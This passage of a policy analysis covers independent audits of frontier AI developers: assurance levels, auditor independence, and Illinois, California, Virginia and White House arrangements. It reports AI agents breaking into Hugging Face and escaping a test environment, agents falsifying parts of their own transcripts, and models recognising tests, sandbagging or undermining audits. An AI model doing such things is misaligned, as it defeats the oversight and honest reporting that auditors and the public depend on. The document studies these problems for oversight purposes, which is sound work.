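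New York could borrow the impact ratio from decades of discrimination law, but researchers have no agreed measure of the risk that a model will escape human control. If a law prescribed one too early, developers might concentrate on that number and neglect other dangers, just as an employer can publish a good ratio for a tool that does not work. Leaving the method entirely to auditors would allow the cherry-picking that New York's auditors described. A law could at least require auditors to explain how they chose their evidence and estimate how much was missing, as METR's investigators did at OpenAI when they traced a random sample of the agents' messages.

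## A proposal for four levels of audit

New York's rules specify which ratios auditors must calculate but not how closely they must check the underlying data, so readers can't tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed that auditors of frontier developers state how much confidence each audit justifies, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

Under the paper's definition, a frontier AI auditor verifies what a developer says about safety and security, and evaluates the company's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information". If auditors only verified claims, a company could pass by claiming very little. For example, an auditor could easily confirm the statement "we thought about safety before deploying this system", but the public would learn almost nothing from it.

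Audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by models, information security, and harms from how people relate to AI, such as emotional dependence. According to the paper, California's SB 53 doesn't address this last category.

### AVERI and its founder

Miles Brundage, the lead author, published the paper as the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a US nonprofit he cofounded, launched. He worked at OpenAI for seven years and left in October 2024, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) adds that he led OpenAI's policy research and AGI readiness teams.

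AVERI is a think tank and does not intend to become an auditor, though it works with companies on pilot audits. At its launch it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. Its donors include the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, the specialised insurer AI Underwriting Company, and some current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers. Brundage wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that no donor provides a majority of the money, and disclosed that Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab had offered AVERI free use of their models.

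These rules are looser than METR's, which exclude donations from employees of frontier developers. Looser rules are easier to accept in a think tank than in an organisation that judges particular companies. The insurer has a more direct interest. It writes standards that auditors could check, and two of its staff co-wrote the paper.

### Why the audit covers the whole company

An auditor can be right about a model and still wrong about the company that built it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways to make one:

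- The auditor examines the best-known product while a riskier research model runs elsewhere in the company.
- The company changes the set-up after the audit, for example by giving the model a new tool or loosening a filter.
- The parts are safe separately but not together. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm when other software has it work through a long series of small steps.
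- The company protects its public product well but guards the model's weights badly, so a thief could run the model without any safeguards.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows the danger of auditing only products on sale. Such an audit would not have included the research model that did most of the damage. Also, no model test would have revealed how the on-call staff would respond to an alert.

The paper therefore proposes that auditors examine governance and computing hardware as well as models and software. Governance includes who makes decisions, how staff handle incidents, and whether the culture tolerates shortcuts. Hardware matters because large models need a great deal of computing power. If a company can't account for how it used its chips, it may have trained or run a model that the auditor doesn't know about.

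### The four levels

The table summarises the levels. The authors describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | Confidence it would justify | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system, mainly by querying it, plus its written reasoning and some internal documents | The system has no glaring problems | $300,000–600,000 |
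| AAL-2, moderate | Several months | Key systems with safeguards removed, samples of logs, incident records, staff in several departments | The company's claims hold in the areas examined, unless it is deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Everything, including weights, training data and internal messages about safety | The conclusion is very likely true, and most concealment would come to light | Several million dollars a year |
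| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, with unannounced inspections and tests of the hardware | The conclusion holds even if the company tries hard to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on the company's statements. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mostly on direct evidence, repeats a sample of the company's tests, and checks that the model being audited is the one the company deployed. At AAL-3, the auditor can examine any part of the company, and an oversight body can read the full report and inspect the auditor's work.

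AAL-4 is modeled on arms control rather than accounting. Several independent teams would check tamper-evident records from the company's chips, and whistleblowers could earn rewards for revealing hidden computing. According to the proposal, governments might need this much certainty to enforce an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

Most outside evaluators have only the access that ordinary users have, which is less than AAL-1 requires. The paper places the best existing work, including METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, at AAL-1. It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

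The January proposal projected that AAL-2 would become feasible by the middle of 2026, and that AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. AVERI has since piloted a secure way to give auditors access, according to MINT. METR's August investigation at OpenAI doesn't fit the scale neatly, because the investigators read far more internal material than AAL-1 requires but had only six days on site and no access to the main model.

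### One claim at four levels

Suppose a developer claims that it tested a new model's hacking skills before letting its own staff use it.

At AAL-1, the auditor spends a few weeks querying the model, reads the company's test report, and obtains a signed statement about when the tests took place. The auditor could report that its own tests gave similar results and that it found nothing that contradicted the company's account. But the only evidence that the tests came first would be the company's statement.

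At AAL-2, the auditor can compare the dates in a sample of test logs with the record of the decision to give staff access. It can also repeat some of the tests and ask engineers when they began using the model. It could then conclude that the company tested the model before giving staff access and followed its own rules. It might still miss that a few engineers had been using an earlier version for weeks, if this appeared in neither the logs nor the interviews.

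At AAL-3, the auditor watches all major training runs and deployments as they happen. It could extend its conclusion from one model to the whole company and report that no model above an agreed size had gone into internal use untested. It would have to assume that its monitoring equipment worked and that nobody had tampered with it. At AAL-4, the auditor could report the same even if managers had tried to deceive it, although they might conceivably have evaded it in a way nobody had foreseen.

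None of these conclusions shows that the test was any good. The levels mostly measure how hard it would be for a company to mislead its auditor, so an AAL-4 auditor could prove almost beyond doubt that a company ran a test on time even if the test was useless. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to judge the quality of tests, but more access to the company does not by itself give auditors a better test.

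AAL-2 looks like the most useful level for failures such as OpenAI's in June and July. OpenAI had a record of the 27 June alert, and nobody has suggested that it was hiding that record from an auditor. An AAL-2 auditor would see incident records and logs of how staff escalated problems. If the auditor had already been working in the company and its sample had included the alert, it could have asked why the test was still running.

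### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants have long distinguished two degrees of confidence. For limited assurance, an accountant mainly asks questions and looks for figures that don't make sense, then reports having found nothing to suggest the accounts were wrong. For reasonable assurance, the accountant tests the evidence behind the figures and gives a positive opinion that the accounts are fair.

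If a shop reports $1 million of stock, an accountant giving limited assurance might ask how staff counted it and compare the total with last year's. One giving reasonable assurance would also go to the warehouse, count a sample of the boxes and check the prices against invoices. Neither accountant would open every box, and a determined fraudster could fool both.

Brundage and colleagues match AAL-1 to limited assurance and AAL-2 to reasonable assurance, while AAL-3 and AAL-4 go beyond anything an accountant normally offers. Their name for AAL-2, "moderate assurance", could confuse accountants, whose standards describe reasonable assurance as a high level of confidence. Brundage and colleagues also concede that work at AAL-1 would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. Accountants usually call a limited-assurance examination of accounts a "review".

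### How financial audit differs

Financial auditors work from settled, detailed rules that define revenue and debt, and they have rough thresholds for how large an error must be to matter. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI has no generally accepted criteria of this kind, and laws such as SB 53 provide few. Experts also don't agree on how much a model must change before an earlier audit stops being valid.

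Investors can also sue accounting firms for bad work, and regulators can discipline them. An AI auditor with a few dozen staff could never pay for the harm that a product with hundreds of millions of users might cause. It might also fear a lawsuit from a developer whose share price fell after a critical report. The proposal includes legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice, but it warns against a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable. Such a law would be hard to draft, because generous protection would remove one of an auditor's main reasons to be careful.

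AI auditing could also inherit the biggest weakness of financial audit: the client chooses and pays the auditor. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen had a lot to lose by objecting to Enron's accounts, and some of its consultants had helped design what its auditors later examined. In other fields, rules often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A specialist auditor of frontier AI would struggle to stay below that limit because frontier developers are so few.

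The money for audits could instead come from insurers, business customers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the whole industry. Insurers are a promising choice because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. The paper cites one of the few experiments on how auditors are paid, which Esther Duflo and colleagues ran at factories in India. They assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. The auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment.

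The proposal recommends no particular alternative to developers paying their auditors, though it calls for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. It requires payment from another source only at AAL-3. At the two levels it recommends now, a developer could therefore still choose and pay its auditor, subject to safeguards such as disclosure and, at AAL-2, waiting periods for staff who move between developer and auditor.

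### Immature tests and models that recognise them

Even a well-paid and honest auditor needs tests that work. The worst behaviour testers find is only a lower limit on what a model might do, because a more skilled or patient tester could find something worse. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often have limited access, information and time. Brundage and colleagues also list practical problems, such as developers updating a model during a test.

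The proposal would set lasting goals for audits and let the methods change as the science improves. Auditors would choose their own tests and write down in advance what would count as a failure, which would make a bad result harder to explain away. This approach should keep audits from becoming a rigid checklist, but it does not supply the settled methods that Cotra found missing.

A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model that can both deceive and recognise tests could appear harmless in testing and act differently afterwards. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person they were talking to, but that newer ones no longer do. "We don't really know how to solve it as a field," he said.

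Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that this doesn't help auditors anticipate new problems. Apollo Research wants evaluators to have white-box access, which lets them inspect a model's internal workings as well as its answers. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* recommends that policymakers keep models' reasoning readable, and notes that outside evaluators lack the time and access to test for evaluation awareness rigorously.

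The proposal by Brundage and colleagues covers some of this. At AAL-2, auditors would use a model's internals to look for deliberate underperformance, and at AAL-3 they would study those internals comprehensively. But the scale is mainly about deception by companies, and a model could deceive both an honest company and its auditor. In January, Brundage and colleagues thought models were at least a few months from being able to plan in very sophisticated ways to undermine an audit. By July, some of OpenAI's agents were falsifying small parts of their own transcripts. That is far from defeating an audit, but auditors rely on such transcripts.

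### The shortage of qualified auditors

Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI. They put METR at roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research at 15 to 20. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role it doesn't understand. People with those skills can usually earn much more working for the developers.

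Demand for audits is also about to grow. Large American AI companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Illinois will require annual audits from 2028 (DLA Piper, 2026).

In his interview with Kahn, Brundage responds by proposing "dream teams" drawn from accounting firms, cybersecurity companies, AI safety nonprofits and universities. The paper also proposes training and accreditation, and suggests that people who recently left a developer could do narrow technical work without leading the audit. Mixed teams sensibly combine skills, since accountants know how to check records and security testers know how to break into systems. But every team would also need people who can tell whether a model is hiding what it can do, and mixing teams doesn't increase the number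 of people with that skill.

The shortage also makes independence harder. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September. METR said he joined after the investigation ended. Such ties are hard to avoid in a field this small, and a strict rule against them would exclude many of the people best able to do the work.

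Brundage also worries that if demand rises too quickly, auditors may churn out poor audits to meet unrealistic deadlines and make a profit. New York's employers and auditors have already provided examples of this in a much simpler field.

### False reassurance

A poor audit can be worse than none if it persuades people to stop asking questions. Part of the problem is that the public thinks a financial audit guarantees there is no fraud, while auditors promise much less. Financial auditors call this the "expectations gap." Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who formerly worked on responsible AI at Meta, argues that outside testing alone won't make frontier models safe, and she wants audits that can change how companies behave (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026).

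Brundage and colleagues intend the levels to prevent false reassurance. Every report would state its level, what it left out and why, and the conditions under which its conclusions hold. A certificate would lapse or drop to a lower level after an important change to the model or the company. They also oppose giving developers broad protection from lawsuits in return for shallow audits.

These measures would mostly help insurers, regulators and large customers, who have reason to read the details. A developer could truthfully advertise that it had passed an independent audit after a three-week AAL-1 examination of a single product, and few customers would know how little the audit covered. Calling AAL-1 a "review", another term from accounting, could reduce this risk.

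## Compulsory and voluntary audits in the United States

In 2026 Illinois and the White House each arranged for outsiders to audit frontier developers, but neither specified how thorough an audit has to be. Illinois law requires the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Under the White House accord, six companies have promised to hire one by the end of 2026, but they face no penalty if they don't. California and Virginia have concentrated on who may audit developers and what standards those auditors should meet.

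### Illinois: an audit every year from 2028

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, five days before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. California and New York already imposed safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, but Illinois went further by requiring an annual audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law covers OpenAI and Anthropic, among other companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*.

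The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* closely follows California's SB 53. It uses the same definitions of a large frontier developer, catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably fall below its reporting threshold too. However, it requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours, while SB 53 allows 15 days. The law firm DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have effectively created a national standard, because developers offer the same models across the country.

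Some of the Act takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor begin on 1 January 2028. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that has 90 days to hire an auditor. The Act sets no deadline for completing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

The auditor must be competent, which includes having employed or contracted people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result. The Act doesn't define "financial interest". It would clearly exclude an auditor that owned shares in the developer, but it is less clear whether it would exclude one that also sells the developer advice, or one that accepts free use of its models, as METR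 does. The Act also sets no waiting period for people who move between auditor and developer.

Auditors have a legal right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including the unredacted versions of documents the company has published. METR's investigators had no such right at OpenAI. However, the Act does not expressly entitle auditors to interview staff or run a model. To protect trade secrets and security, the developer may also make auditors work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Such limits are understandable for model weights, but they could make it hard to trace a random sample of messages through a company's records, as METR's investigators did at OpenAI.

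The audit covers one section of the Act. The auditor checks whether the developer published a framework on the required topics and follows it, published reports on its new models, sent the state its summaries of risks from internal use, and avoided misleading statements. The framework must cover the developer's internal use of its models, so the audit can cover models that are not on sale. But the duty to report incidents is in a different section, and the auditor need not check whether the developer fulfilled it unless the developer also promised in its framework to report incidents.

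Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards, but nobody has agreed on any for frontier AI safety. In practice, the main criterion will be the company's own framework, so the audit will be easy to pass if the framework is vague. The best protection against this is a separate requirement that the auditor assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough power. An auditor could use this requirement to criticise a company that had committed to very little, even if it had kept all its commitments.

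The auditor's report must also describe any material breaches of the section, explain them and recommend improvements. It must disclose the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes these redactions after the auditor has finished, and nobody has to confirm that they hide nothing important. The state is entitled only to the redacted copy, although another provision exempts any unredacted copy it holds from public records law, which implies that officials might obtain one.

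Suppose a company promises in its framework that staff will pause any test in which a model escapes its test environment, and the auditor finds that staff ignored an alert about an escape. The auditor would report a material breach and recommend a remedy. The Act does not require the company to adopt the remedy, but a company that breaks its own framework violates the Act, so the attorney general could sue, using the report as a guide to the evidence. If the company had made no such promise, the auditor could still criticise staff for ignoring the alert, but the attorney general would probably have no violation to sue over.

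The Act caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit thorough enough to rely mostly on direct evidence costs $1 million or more, so a company that skipped its first audit might pay less than one that commissioned a good one. But the companies covered can easily afford both the fine and the audit, and openly refusing would damage their reputation. A company that wants to save money is more likely to commission a cheap, shallow audit. The Act does little to prevent this, and its penalties apply only to developers, not to auditors.

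### California and Virginia: rules for the auditors

On 9 September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills on auditors, neither of which requires any company to be audited. SB 813, whose final text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to decide how an auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organization". Applicants must explain their qualifications and their proposed tests and methods. The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical staff, manage conflicts of interest, and are independent of the companies they assess. Auditors may accept market-rate fees from those companies if payment does not depend on the result.

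The agency must also convene working groups on standards that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This brings in knowledge the state lacks, but it also gives developers a say in the rules for their own auditors. A designated auditor must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes in its funding, but it does not have to report what it found at any company.

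An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's January analysis, *SB 813* (2026). The final law omits the commission and leaves the work to an existing agency.

A developer does have one legal reason to hire a qualified auditor. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court may consider whether the system had undergone an audit that met the state's standards, but such an audit does not settle the case. This limited protection seems about right, because stronger protection would encourage companies to buy shallow audits to defend themselves against lawsuits.

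The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. According to the legislature's summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 2029 nobody may offer or conduct a covered audit without registering. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Much of METR's work measures what models can do, so METR could probably continue it without registering. A firm might also try to avoid registering by calling its work an evaluation or a review.

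Registered auditors may have no interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and they may not seek a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version of the law would have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit, but the summary of the final law mentions only a restriction during the audit. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register, and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of these rules, and their own licensing board investigates complaints against them.

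Illinois requires audits but has only a few sentences on auditors' competence and independence, while California regulates auditors but leaves audits voluntary. The two laws would work better if one state had both, because a firm that California disqualifies for dishonesty could still audit a developer under Illinois law if the developer considered it competent.

Virginia's legislature reduced a licensing plan to a study. VPAP's *HB797* (2026) describes the original bill, under which auditors could have applied to a state agency for a licence. The version that passed, the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), directs a legislative commission to study whether a framework for such auditors is feasible. The commission must consider, among other things, whether anyone can measure levels of risk from AI, what other states do, and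 what a framework would cost. It must evaluate licensing only if it recommends a framework. The law set a deadline of 1 November 2026 for the commission's report.

Virginia gave the commission $25,000 for the work, according to the General Assembly's budget amendment *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). That is less than a tenth of what Brundage and colleagues estimate for the cheapest audit of a single AI system. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised legislators on the Illinois and California bills, says it expects a licensing bill in Virginia in early 2027 if the study goes as intended.

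Compulsory audits start in Illinois in 2028, and California's register opens by 2029. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit", which may well be true of new legislation.

### The White House accord

The voluntary commitments came sooner. On 29 September, after a meeting at the White House, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) names those who signed for the companies: Amodei for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models, are not on the list. Each company promised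 four things:

1. To monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release, and to make sure they do not hack into other systems.
2. To give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. To have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work.
4. To have an independent committee of the board oversee all this and receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

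The structure resembles the Three Lines Model that banks use. The fourth commitment would give boards a source of information other than their executives, as Schuett had recommended. When OpenAI's executives rejected employees' warnings about monitoring, the employees had no separate route to the board.

But much of the accord is not new. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of the agreed steps or had promised to. OpenAI, for example, had a board committee on safety and security at the time of the break-in. The accord does not specify how quickly a warning must reach such a committee.

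Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no mechanism for enforcing it. It may still have some legal effect, because a company that publicly promises an audit and doesn't carry one out could face a claim that it misled the public. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on a similar argument, though no court has yet ruled on it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against deceptive business practices, but Trump left it out when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors.

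The FTC's chairman nevertheless helps lead the task force that oversees the accord, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The administration calls the task force the Super Intelligence Force, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the group formally adopted its charter in mid-October.

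The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force and the companies agreed on some. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes the news site Semafor, still describes the accord as nonbinding. Stan lists what each company has now undertaken to do:

- **By 31 December 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
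- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

It is a little odd that the deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for the standards they will check. An auditor could use that month to plan the work or to argue for better standards. Arguing for better standards would be useful, but the auditor would then be judging rules it had helped to write. There is no deadline for finishing an audit. As Stan reports the commitments, a company has to announce only the roadmap, so it could meet every deadline without telling the public who its auditor is.

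### What happens to a bad finding

The table compares the arrangements. It omits Virginia, which has not decided any of these points.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may audit | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | From 2029, only registered auditors may check compliance with state law | An "independent external auditor or evaluator", with no further definition |
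| Against what criteria | The Act's rules on frameworks and disclosure, and the developer's own framework | State law; the agency is to work on standards and criteria for auditors by 2028 | Whether the company's own controls work as intended |
| Who reads the report | The developer, then the state and the public, with redactions | The audited company | A committee of the company's board |
| What follows a bad finding | Publication, and a possible fine if the finding is also a violation | Nothing automatic | The internal team and board committee should see that the company fixes it; no penalty |

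Neither Illinois nor the accord lets an auditor stop a release, and both rely heavily on standards the company writes for itself. On paper, the accord is slightly stronger on repairs, because the internal team is supposed to get each problem fixed, while the Illinois auditor only makes recommendations. They differ more in who learns that a company broke its own rules. In Illinois, customers, journalists and rival developers will be able to read about it, unless the company can justify redacting the passage. Under the accord, the finding can stay with directors, who have a duty to the company and good reasons to keep bad news private.

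Illinois also requires an audit every year, even if the company disliked the conclusions of the last one. A signatory of the accord could instead switch to a more agreeable auditor or stop the audits, and the public might not notice.

### Who is trusted to audit

The accord gives companies less than a month from the December meeting to choose an auditor, and people in Washington and the industry disagree about who would be suitable. Curi reports that critics have attacked some evaluators, including individuals at METR, for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of its members consider AI one of the greatest dangers to humanity. The critics also object to evaluators' ties with the companies. One Anthropic employee, for example, had recently left to work at METR.

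These complaints concern opposite biases. Someone who believes that AI could cause a catastrophe might judge a developer too harshly, while someone with friends at the company might be too lenient. Neither suspicion fits METR's August report on the agents' behaviour very well. The report embarrassed OpenAI, and in its own technical report OpenAI largely agreed with METR about the facts. But METR acknowledged that concern for future access had affected some of its wording, so the worry about leniency has more support.

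The state laws would treat these ties differently. Illinois excludes only financial interests, so neither a belief about AI nor a marriage to someone on the board of OpenAI's foundation would clearly disqualify an auditor. California's rule covers any relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair independence. A close family tie would probably count, but membership in a movement is much harder to assess. AI companies and safety officials defended the ties to developers, telling Curi that people from those companies are well suited to evaluate models.

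The alternatives to nonprofits like METR are mostly firms that sell assurance. The defence and technology contractor Booz Allen already evaluates AI systems for clients, and its head of AI, Eric Syphard, complained to Curi that many evaluations measure only performance. They often don't check, for instance, how frequently a model writes insecure software. Accounting firms are interested too, and five weeks after the accord EY published Duggan's *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (2026), a guide for directors. EY sells both consulting and audits, so a company that hired it for advice on the accord would need another firm for an independent opinion on the result.

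The assurance industry has criticised the accord as vague. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not specify who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. An evaluator might agree to a narrow scope or test controls it had helped to design, and customers might take its favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial relationships, and independent checks on their work.

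Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from rules that favoured accredited firms. The criticism is still correct, and the proposed remedies overlap with those of Brundage and colleagues. Desai also concedes that assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence, that technical evaluators understand how models behave, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. The main professional body for American accountants and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer, have announced a service that combines the two kinds of work. It pairs a standard examination of a company's data controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

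Musk proposed in September that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several leading Chinese companies test one another's models before release. Rivals have the skill to find serious flaws and a strong incentive to look for them. But they also have reasons to exaggerate those flaws and to copy what they see, and no company could easily give a competitor access to an unreleased model's internal workings. A former adviser to Trump recommended bringing in John Carmack, a celebrated programmer, who would have the technical skill but could not audit six companies alone.

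### A standards body modelled on FINRA

In July, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a more permanent solution, an American-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, examines the brokers, and can fine or expel them. The industry pays for it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. By mid-September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

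Such a body could set common standards, so that the results for different companies would be comparable, and it could hire specialists at industry salaries. If it also assigned auditors and paid them from a common fund, developers could not choose a lenient auditor, and auditors would not lose income by offending a client.

A purely voluntary version would also lack FINRA's compulsory membership and government oversight. Stockbrokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, and expulsion can end their business, whereas an AI developer could leave a voluntary body and continue selling its models. No government agency could overrule the body if its members wrote weak rules for themselves, which is a serious risk when three or four companies supply most of the money and expertise. Large developers might also write rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow. Hassabis's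 idea is promising if Congress gives the body legal authority and a supervisor, and much less so without them.

OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives that would require frontier developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. This resembles what Amodei proposed for Anthropic, but under the Act a company could not revoke the evaluators' access.

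Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology considers outside testing insufficient by itself. She told Rubio-Licht that it must be accompanied by measurement standards, a way to tell affected outsiders about failed safety checks, a clear division of responsibility, and a duty to fix what the testers find. No American measure so far includes all of these.

### The case for and against self-policing

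Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms of the accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In defense of self-policing, Trump said that the models are very complex and hard for an outsider to examine. A White House official had similarly told Curi before the accord that the companies have the most expertise and are free to slow down if they think the situation is dire. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with room for innovation, including in safety.

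Trump also expects self-interest to keep the companies careful. "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake," he told reporters, adding that they would be policing each other (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The companies' legal risks give this view some support. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in as well as California's lawsuit, and Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" before its stock market launch.

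Voluntary schemes can also move faster. The accord set a deadline for hiring auditors about three months after the signing, while Illinois allowed almost 18 months between the governor's signature and the first audits. A voluntary scheme can also change its methods quickly, which matters when nobody has settled on a good test for whether a model will deceive its developer. New York wrote a formula for bias into its rules on hiring software, and some auditors applied it to randomly generated scores.

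Critics doubt that the companies' interests match the public's. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, pointed to the recent hacking incidents and warned Rugaber and colleagues that the consequences would grow as models improved. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, called for legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers, because the public bears the consequences of their unsafe decisions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk, welcomed the companies' voluntary reporting of incidents but told Curi that goodwill was not enough.

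Lawsuits only partly answer Pascal's objection. They come after the harm, they require victims who can prove what happened, and no company could pay for a catastrophe. The race also weakens self-interest as a safeguard, because a developer that delays a model suffers all the losses from the delay but shares the benefit with everyone. A rule that applied to all American developers would remove some of that disadvantage. But it would not apply to Chinese developers, and Trump believes there is no second place in the contest with China.

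The argument from complexity is a good reason to let companies design their own controls, but a weak reason to let them choose their own auditors and keep the results private, because outsiders who cannot examine a model themselves have a greater need for a report they can trust. The accord would be considerably better if the companies published their auditors' names, terms and main findings. This would take them little time and would not require the government to understand the models.

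Supporters and critics agree that the accord need not be final. Zuckerberg called it "a start", and according to its text, it may later make sense to turn the four steps into law. That would not necessarily strengthen the existing rules. Illinois lets developers follow a federal standard instead of its own Act only if the standard includes equivalent audits and incident reporting, and the four commitments do not require developers to report incidents. But Duball notes that Congress has tried before to override state AI laws. If Congress enacted the accord as written and also overrode the state laws, audits would become compulsory nationwide, but the public would lose its right to read them.

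## How the three communities use the same words

Illinois law, the White House accord and Anthropic's safety policy all provide for independent outsiders to check a developer, but an auditor could count as independent under one and not another. "Risk", "incident" and "audit" also vary in meaning, largely because the people who use them have different jobs.

A safety researcher estimates how a model is likely to behave, and needs words for things that come in degrees. A regulator decides whether a rule applies to a company or an event, so a legal definition has to either include or exclude every case. An auditor tests a claim against criteria, and needs words that lead two auditors with the same evidence to the same conclusion. The table gives the usual meaning of eight words in each job, though a developer's lawyers use the legal meanings and some safety researchers now do auditors' work.

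| Word | Safety team | Regulator | Auditor |
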